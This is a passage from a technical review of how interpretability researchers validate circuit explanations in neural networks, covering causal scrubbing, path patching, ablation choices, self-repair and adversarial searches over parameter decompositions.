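| Two heads check the count and one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis opens | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

The second hypothesis came from looking at sequences with equal counts that start with a closing parenthesis. The count heads treated these as unbalanced, which the first hypothesis did not predict.

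The hypothesis about the nesting head scored only 77% at first and needed a similar correction. Some positions that passed the nesting check still carried a weak signal that the sequence was unbalanced, and one such signal can be enough to change the answer. The test draws a separate input for each position, so a run is likely to include at least one of these signals. If each of 40 positions had a 5% chance of carrying one, 87% of runs would be affected. The score rose to 84% after the researchers accounted for an earlier head that counts parentheses slightly unevenly.

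The two sets of details also interact. Starting from the second row, the details about the count heads add 0.23 to the loss and those about the nesting head add 0.38. Together they add 0.92, which is 0.31 more than the sum of their separate effects and about three times the sampling error of that difference. Testing the two sets separately would have missed a third of the combined increase in loss.

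The percentages make the hypothesis look better than the losses do, because their baseline is the loss with shuffled labels. That loss is 4.30, since the network's confident predictions are then often wrong. Only 26% of the sequences are balanced, and always predicting a 26% chance of balance would give a loss of 0.57 and score 87%, well above the full hypothesis. This comparison is a little unfair to the hypothesis, because the scrubbed network stays very confident and each mistake adds a lot to its loss. It still classifies 82% of sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

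### Induction heads

The second experiment tested a well-known explanation of how language models repeat earlier text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, the model can predict "ley" by induction. In the standard account, an attention head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer locates that mark and copies the token at that position.

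*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer attention-only model. Resampling the entire output of the two induction heads raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. This is the baseline, which differs from the one in the parentheses experiment, and the percentages measure how much of that 0.053 increase a hypothesis recovers.

The researchers tested the account's claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together. The last column of the table shows the score to expect if the errors did not interact, which is 100% minus the three separate shortfalls.

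| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Expected without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| Adds the typical attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 59% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 75% |
| Adds the full outputs of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Replaces those outputs with simpler approximations | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 85% |
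| Adds special cases for some punctuation and short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The standard account leaves out most of what these heads use. Some of the researchers who developed it had roughly predicted the score, so they evidently regarded the account as a simplification.

Each refinement came from examining what the previous hypothesis had treated as irrelevant. For example, three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their attention differs from text to text, so resampling it hurt the model's performance a lot. But copies of the same token supply the same information, so the researchers could approximate these heads as always attending to the current token and resample only the approximation error.

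In the standard account, the three errors together do less damage than the sum of what each does alone, probably because copying the wrong value does little further harm when a head already attends to the wrong position. This interaction almost disappears as the hypotheses improve. In the parentheses experiment, the interaction increased the damage instead, so we can't assume either its size or its sign.

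### Why resample instead of deleting

Later layers may depend on a component's usual average or spread even if its value on a particular input carries no useful information for the task. Resampling preserves the component's usual distribution and removes only the connection with the current input, so Redwood Research prefers it to zero and mean ablation.

The appendix gives three objections to the alternatives. First, a component may never take the value zero or its mean, in which case later layers have not learned to handle that value. Second, substituting such a value can shift the output in an arbitrary direction. If mean ablation happens to raise a model's estimates, it will seem harmful on data where they were already too high and helpful where they were too low.

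The remaining objection to using a constant is that it removes variation the network may respond to. Suppose a network has a backup module that takes over whenever module M2 outputs 0. Setting M2's output to zero switches on the backup, so the network's output barely changes and M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal value from a different input, so the backup stays off and performance falls.

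Resampling can also create unnatural conditions. Each activation is realistic on its own, but the test of the full parentheses hypothesis mixed activations from as many as 51 inputs, a combination no single sequence would produce. This would do no harm if the hypothesis were exactly right. But when an approximate hypothesis scores badly, we can't tell from the score alone how much of the damage would occur on real inputs.

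### Path patching and automated searches

A related method, path patching, resamples particular paths through a network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the recipient in a sentence. The researchers ran the model on an original prompt and an altered one, then changed one head's output to its value on the altered prompt. They held the other heads fixed and recorded the resulting input to a later component. In a final run, they changed only that input and measured the effect on the prediction.

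Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two residual layers, f0 and f1. Giving each path its own copy of the input turns the output into

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. To test whether f1 is unaffected by what f0 computes, the experimenter changes only x3. The method is a special case of causal scrubbing in which a path either matters completely or not at all, and it needs only two inputs per run.

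The main score averages the size of the change on each input, so improvements on some inputs cannot offset damage on others. The paper notes that this average can still be small when a few changes are very large, and that the maximum would be a better measure where rare failures matter. On induction in a similar two-layer model, the explanation improved from 28.2% to 73.5% after several refinements. One refinement came from finding that an induction head also made any token that had already appeared more likely to appear again.

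The choice of replacement inputs determines what the test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the words "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model completed this with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head lowered the rate to 82.5%, but changing only the number in that head's input left the rate at 88.0%. The head apparently helps the model recognize that there is a number, but not which number it is. A researcher interested only in how the model uses the number's value could call the head irrelevant.

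ACDC, a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues that drew on causal scrubbing, automates the search for a candidate circuit by testing a network's connections one at a time. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a faster alternative, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates are linear, so they can miss interactions like the one in ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

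### How researchers test circuits now

Full causal scrubbing never became routine. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is because they are unimpressive. He still considers the metric the most reasonable one available, but says he was wrong to think he knew what a given percentage meant. He would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

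*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate an explanation. The other is the interchange intervention, in which the experimenter replaces a part that does matter and predicts how the output should change. In the three-number example, the input (5, 0, 7) should give "true", and replacing A's activation with its value on (1, 0, 2) should change the answer to "false". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory of interchange interventions.

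Many recent studies use simpler tests that give each circuit a faithfulness score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside a circuit with its average activation and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is a measure of the behavior and "nothing" means that the experimenter has ablated every component. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 90%. The study also ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A complete circuit should then leave a score near 0, while a higher score suggests that other components can do the same job.

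Because such scores depend on the replacement, some researchers repeat their tests with several replacements. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples to add 1 to every sum. Ablating the heads thought to be responsible returned it to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares removal with two kinds of patching. As a further check, *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) compares each circuit with random ones of the same size.

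In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which nearly all weights are 0. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to choose the right closing quotation mark. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance.

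Gao and colleagues also used one explanation in the way Shlegeris recommends. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

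## What resampling tests can miss

Whether a resampling test catches a mistake in an explanation depends on which components it replaces together.

### Backup and cancellation

Suppose a network's output is 1 when components A and B are both present. If B is a backup for A, either one is enough to produce that output:

| Backup | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 1 | 0 |

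If they cancel instead, A adds 1 to the output, B subtracts 1, and the rest of the network supplies 1:

| Cancellation | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 2 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 |

Removing one component at a time reveals the cancellation but not the backup, and removing both does the opposite. The interaction is −1 for the backup, as for any two redundant parts, but 1 − 2 − 0 + 1 = 0 for the cancellation, so components can matter even when their interaction is 0.

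With resampling, the result also depends on where the replacements come from. Suppose both components carry the same answer in the backup case. In the cancellation case, suppose A contributes t and B contributes −t, where t varies across inputs.

| Test | Finds the backup | Finds the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each component alone | No | Yes |
| Remove both | Yes | No |
| Measure the interaction | Yes | No |
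| Resample both from the same other input | Yes | No |
| Resample each from a different input | Yes | Usually |

Redwood Research considers both ways of resampling reasonable because they test slightly different hypotheses. If a researcher claims only that A and B together contribute nothing, resampling them from the same input is the right test, and in the cancellation case the claim is true.

An explanation that names only A also passes in the backup case, because the test replaces B and leaves A alone. The explanation identifies A as enough to produce the behavior, but wrongly implies that the behavior would fail without A.

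The cancellation table assumes that B always subtracts 1. If B reads A and subtracts whatever A added, removing A also removes B's contribution. The output stays at 1, so A looks irrelevant even when tested alone.

### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's top answer, then resampled the layer and measured how far the score fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since losing a layer could also disrupt later ones, but it was usually smaller.

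In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

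*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads, on general text and in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and resampling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes resampling a helpful head raised the score.

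The final normalization may have accounted for 30% of the compensation. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

A well-studied case is the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57. Removing the three main heads that supply the name changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

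Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method therefore removes the main heads and checks which other heads' effects grow. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. To use it, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

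### Opposition that is already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal. They gradually changed those neurons from their normal values to their values for the opposite judgment.

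Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions. As the signal changed, 68 of them changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those worked against the signal. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would stay flat and then jump. The straight-line pattern holds only within the neurons' normal range, and the team chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Compensation of this kind is no easier to find with ordinary tests, because a direction can contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still respond strongly when the signal changes.

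The amount of compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough name-retrieving heads from Pythia models to reduce the correct name's lead by 0.5. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored 0.55, slightly more than was lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained. This is partly because some heads in the smaller model normally subtract 1.1 from the lead, and they subtract less after the removal. Such heads in the larger model normally subtract only 0.2. On this task, removing heads therefore understates their contribution much less in the larger model.

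Cancellation is common even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2, which many circuit experiments use, was one of the two exceptions, so those experiments may underestimate how much cancellation happens in newer models.

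### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose a test makes 10,000 independent random draws and the model's answer never changes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. If a failure happens once in a million draws, the test would miss it 99% of the time and would need about 3 million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

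The draws must also be independent. If 10,000 tokens come from 100 documents, and a failure affects either all of a document's tokens or none, the test has only 100 independent draws, and the limit on the share of documents that fail is about 3%. Researchers who revise an explanation after looking at its failures need new draws, because the revised version already fits the old ones.

A resampling test that finds no failures does not limit how bad a failure can be. In the earlier example, h2 is 0 except on one input in 10,000, where it is +20 or −20. A test of 1,000 draws has about an 82% chance of containing no nonzero values, in which case the measured average change is exactly 0. The worst change, from +20 to −20 or the reverse, occurs only about once in 200 million draws because it requires both a rare input and a rare replacement.

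Testing every combination of m components takes 2^m tests. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, testing all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples is manageable, but there are about 2 × 10^43 combinations in all. Testing only pairs and triples can miss larger interactions. If any one of 11 heads could produce a behavior alone, every test that left at least one of them in place would preserve the behavior and pass. A test that removed each head independently with probability one half would remove all 11 only once in 2,048 tries on average.

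Gong and colleagues' method needs only 284 evaluations for GPT-2 small because it fixes the three main heads and tests the other 141 one at a time. It measures each head's total interaction with the removed set without listing the individual interactions, but it can miss backup heads that replace each other.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

A false explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known correct explanations. The method could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but it did not reliably reject false or incomplete ones.

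An explanation can pass a resampling test by dividing an error into pieces. The earlier neuron that computes (x1 + x2)² instead of x1² + x2² has an error of 2x1x2, with a mean square of 4. A researcher can write this error as x1x2 + x1x2 and treat the halves as separate and unimportant. If the test draws each half from a different input, they partly cancel, and the mean square falls to 2. The scrubbed network then looks better than the real one, which can hide the damage from leaving out something useful elsewhere.

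Redwood Research gives another example of a hypothesis that brings in correct answers unnoticed. A model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute, so its guesses are right half the time. Half the rounds are easy, and in these a correct answer scores 2 points and a wrong one scores −1. In the other half, the hard rounds, a correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The model sensibly guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points per round.

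The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing may therefore replace a hard input with any input for which the hypothesis predicts the same output. Half of these are easy inputs on which the model happens to guess the hard round's correct bit. The scrubbed model then earns 10 points in half of the hard rounds, which raises its overall average to about 2.6.

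Most researchers would be suspicious of a score this far above the original. The danger is greater when such a gain offsets a loss from another mistake, because the total then looks right.

Errors can also cancel in the average because the test compares losses instead of outputs. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix imagines a model that computes sin(x), evaluated on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that computes cos(x) has the same average squared error over a full cycle, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the outputs differ.

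The commenter suggests comparing the outputs directly. A reply points out that this would still miss some omissions. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) matches every output but omits two components that cancel. Matching outputs also requires explaining noise that may not matter. If the goal is to explain why the model follows sin(x), the replies recommend measuring the model's distance from sin(x) instead of its loss.

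Some criticisms of causal scrubbing depend on how detailed the hypothesis is. Scrubbing cannot distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step, since both give the same result. But according to a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis that divides one algorithm into its steps should fail on a model that uses the other.

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. It proposes letting a critic add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the predicted score changes much. In the guessing game, the critic could add that replacements must come from the same kind of round, which brings the average back to 0.25. For the divided error, the critic could require both halves to come from the same input, which brings the mean square back to 4. The proposal is incomplete because a critic may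 want to divide the network in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis, and nobody had worked out how to combine the two.

### How the score depends on the method

Replacing a component deletes information about the current input and may also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect "spoofing" and try to minimize it. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over the task. No replacement chosen independently of the input can change them less on average, because the expected change from a random replacement is an average over constants and so can't be smaller than the change from the best constant.

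For the median component of GPT-2 small on the recipient task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that the usual methods mostly measure spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also affects how close a circuit looks to the best possible. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit found had only 29% less error than the hand-built recipient circuit of the same size. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one.

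Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well the model could do without a component, but it is a lenient test of whether the component is irrelevant. In Redwood Research's earlier example, a backup takes over whenever module M2 outputs 0. Optimal ablation could set M2's output to 0, which would make M2 seem to hardly matter even though the normal model depends on it. The constants it uses are also fitted to the task, so they can supply any information that all the task's prompts share.

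The number of components to which a prediction is attributed depends on how researchers measure contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that contributions against the predicted token are typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favor. Counting components by the absolute size of their contributions attributes one prediction to between 3,000 and 200,000 of them, while measuring against the net contribution gives dozens.

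### Testing against alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has similar problems, because several popular methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. They propose testing each explanation against an explicit alternative.

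The simplest alternative explanation for a good result is that the same method would do as well on a randomized network. Méloux and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the analysis was repeated on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer had to outperform all of them to be significant at the usual 5% level.

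They regard this as a very low bar. A harder problem is that several explanations may fit all the evidence. In the backup example, a circuit containing only A and one containing only B both reproduce the behavior, and running the same test on more samples will never distinguish them. Researchers need to add a test whose result would differ depending on which explanation is right, such as removing A, or report that the evidence is insufficient to choose between them.

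For a more informative comparison in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that lay at similar depths to the three main heads and did about as much damage when removed. They kept the 16 closest matches and repeated their search for backups after removing each set. The probability of ranking a backup above a non-backup head was 94% after removing the main heads, but about 40%, slightly worse than chance, after removing the matched sets. So disrupting the model by a similar amount was not enough to expose the backups.

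## Searching for the most damaging ablation

Random sampling rarely finds the few combinations of removals that do the most damage, but an optimizer can search for them directly. It starts from some ablation, calculates which small adjustments would change the output most, makes them, and repeats.

### What a search can establish

Let M be the largest change in output that any permitted ablation can cause. A proof puts an upper limit on M, while a search puts a lower limit on it, because finding an ablation that changes the output by 5 shows that M is at least 5. In the example with 12 random matrices, combining a search with the product of the norms would place the largest stretch between about 5.8 and 4,096.

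A search that finds no harmful ablation doesn't put an upper limit on the damage, because it may have missed one. Most searches use gradient ascent, which moves in the direction where the damage rises fastest. Suppose the damage is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (0,0) the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient ascent stays there and finds a maximum of 0. If it starts at (0.6, 0.6), it climbs to (1,1) and finds the true maximum of 1.

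Research on adversarial examples shows that a failed search can be very misleading. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual attacks are a tractable substitute for the true worst case, so a model can learn to defeat the attack while remaining vulnerable. Its gradient-free search methods cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defenses to near zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defenses are incorrect.

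### Splitting the weights into pieces

The largest search of this kind for explanations uses parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it required too much compute for all but very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices.

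For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of one piece with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Removing the second piece doesn't change the output on the input (1, 0), and the same is true of the first piece on (0, 1). A decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts how much each piece matters on each input. It gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. An ablation then multiplies the piece by

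m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the method allows partial as well as full removal. The decomposition is supposed to satisfy a very strong condition: on each input, the output should stay about the same for every possible choice of all the r values at once.

Training also penalizes high importance. Without this penalty, the second network could give every piece an importance of 1, which would permit no removals and so pass every test.

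### Random and chosen removals

Nobody can check every choice of r, so Stochastic Parameter Decomposition draws the values at random during training. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but random draws mainly test the average case. Suppose 1,000 pieces that supposedly don't matter each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with 500 of each sign. Random partial removal typically moves the output by about 0.09 because most of the changes cancel, but removing only the 500 negative pieces moves it by 5.

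In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an attack to the training that uses gradient ascent to search for the r values that change the model's predictions most, while the decomposition learns to withstand them. When they trained a decomposition with random removals alone, the attack could make the predictions worse than random guessing.

Running a fresh attack at every training step would take a lot of compute, so they keep one set of r values throughout training and improve it by three steps on each new batch of text. They acknowledge that the decomposition might trap the attack where it cannot improve, a weakness Uesato and colleagues described. For evaluation, they start a new attack on each batch and run it for longer.

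### Results on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into pieces and left the embeddings whole. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position, or between 8 and 9 per matrix, whereas a full matrix of this size would need 768.

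The original model had a loss of 2.71, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens. Random removal raised the loss to 2.84, or about 17 tokens, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Removing every piece with an importance of 0 raised the loss to 2.94, which the model had reached after 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the attacks with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives token i a probability p_i and the ablated model gives it q_i, the divergence is

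sum over i of p_i × log(p_i / q_i).

The divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly. A divergence of 0.83 means that, for tokens drawn from the original model's predictions, the ablated model's probabilities are typically too low by a factor of 2.3.

| Attack steps | KL divergence | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 46 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 9 × 10^10 |
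| 320 | 40.2 | 3 × 10^17 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is much worse than that because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, as Bushnaq and colleagues note in the web version of the paper.

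Each figure in the table is a lower limit on the worst case. The decomposition would have looked fairly robust if the evaluation had stopped at 20 steps, but the damage shows no sign of leveling off even at 320. An attack that finds the right combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to ablate can destroy the model's predictions.

The attack also controls the remainder, which is the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its pieces. The decomposition always treats the remainder as unimportant. The table doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the remainder rather than the pieces.

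It is also unclear whether the attack found real mechanisms that the decomposition missed or lined up many tiny effects, as in the example with 1,000 pieces. The researchers made the second possibility less likely by requiring the attack to use the same r values for all 128 texts in a batch, but it could still tune about 39,000 values to the batch's 65,536 token positions. Applying the same values to new text would help distinguish the two, because a missed mechanism should cause damage there too.

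### A circuit of six pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her", first without an attack and then with one.

| How they found the circuit | Pieces | Only the circuit kept | Others removed at random | Others removed by attack |
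|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With an attack | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that something is missing. The six pieces promote the right answer without the parts of the model that promote other answers or hold those parts in check. Random removals didn't expose the problem, and a search that used them found a circuit of 14 pieces that also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

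The failure refutes the claim that everything outside the six pieces is irrelevant, but not the weaker claim that the six are enough when everything else is absent. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say their results cast some doubt on circuits found by most other methods, which use random replacements or remove as much as they can. The concern is reasonable, but their direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and they attacked pieces of weights rather than the attention heads and neurons in most published circuits.

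Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with mean ablation and describe the circuits as "by no means maximally faithful". Early in their project, they found that meeting just one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder than passing a test with mean ablation.

The attack on the 150-piece circuit was also fairly weak. It took only four steps and could choose removals only among pieces that mattered somewhere on the prompt, with the rest removed at random. Damage to the whole model grew quickly with more steps, so a longer attack might lower the probability well below 0.443.

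### Combining explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness mainly so that they can combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one input and a second set explains its output on another, keeping both sets should explain both outputs. Repeating this could build an account of a whole behavior, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

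Explanations that each work alone can fail when combined. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, and a decomposition splits that weight into three pieces of 2, one for each of three inputs, and a fourth piece of −4. The pieces add up to 2, as they should. On each input, the decomposition marks that input's own piece as important and the other three as irrelevant. Keeping only the important piece gives exactly the right output, but keeping the pieces for two inputs multiplies by 4, which is wrong for both. Testing each explanation separately would never reveal that the decomposition is just a lookup table.

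The robustness condition rules out such cases. For the first input, keeping S1 and S2 together is one of the permitted ablations, because it keeps all of S1 and some irrelevant pieces and removes the others. If no permitted ablation changes the output by more than ε, this one doesn't either. The same limit holds after combining a thousand explanations, because the result is still a permitted ablation for every input. Errors would therefore not accumulate as they do in the layer-by-layer recursion, where they add up or multiply.

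The argument is valid, but a large ε makes the guarantee weak, and the attacks show that ε is enormous for the current decomposition. Combining explanations may still work in practice. Combinations are a small and special group of ablations, since they keep pieces that matter on other inputs, and the attack may have found something quite different. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future attacks target sums of pieces that matter for other inputs in the batch. Such attacks would test more directly whether explanations can be combined. For now, they say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for this.

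One experiment suggests that training on many kinds of removal makes explanations of different layers work better together. It compared the decomposition with transcoders, which replace each MLP block with a simpler network built from learned features. Some transcoders were trained to preserve the model's predictions, with each one receiving the original model's activations. The best of these raised the loss by 0.18. When each transcoder's input instead included the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. It was less accurate than the best transcoders under the conditions they were trained for, but far less sensitive to errors from other layers.

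### Whether complete robustness is desirable

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the decomposition to withstand every possible attack. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels out, but an attack could make it add up, as in the example with 1,000 pieces. To withstand every attack, the decomposition would have to count all those circuits as important, which would make the explanation too long to be useful.

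As a practical standard, they propose instead that the decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to make. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the pieces that matter only in biological contexts. That choice is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if it does, the edited model will probably misbehave only on that input. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

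Their attack is also stricter than it needs to be, because it can remove one rank-one piece of a mechanism and keep another, although in a sensible explanation they would be a single unit.

The practical standard makes sense for editing a model, but it is weaker evidence that the unused circuits can never matter. An unusual input could make their noise line up even if nothing is removed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the model was, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. If the same is true of large models, an explanation that dismisses this noise omits something an attacker could use.

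### Interactions among the pieces that matter

A small ε would limit interactions among the pieces that an explanation leaves out. Removing either or both of two such pieces can change an output score by at most ε. Their interaction combines those three changes, so it can be at most 3ε.

No such limit applies to interactions among important pieces, because the permitted ablations never remove them completely. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary measurement of these interactions in the MLP blocks. For two pieces c and d that feed the same layer of neurons, they multiply two ratios:

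I(c, d) = (Σ |U_ic| |U_id| / Σ U_ic²) × (Σ |s_c| |s_d| / Σ s_c²).

In the first ratio, U_ic is the weight from piece c to neuron i, and the sums run over neurons. In the second, s_c is piece c's activation multiplied by its importance, and the sums run over token positions. The result is large if the two pieces feed the same neurons strongly and are active at the same token positions. It is 1 when a piece is compared with itself.

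The order of the pieces matters. If c feeds a neuron with weight 2 and d feeds it with weight 1, the first ratio is 0.5 for I(c, d) and 2 for I(d, c). The larger contribution has more influence over whether the neuron switches on, so c affects what d does more than d affects what c does.

In the first layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that the researchers had already grouped into a single component, or involved a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. Training plausibly keeps most interactions small, because a network that looks up the Eiffel Tower's location and adds months of the year in the same MLP block will make mistakes if the two computations interfere. The researchers also speculate that pieces are hard to remove safely if many of them interact, in which case the search for removable pieces would favor simple interactions.

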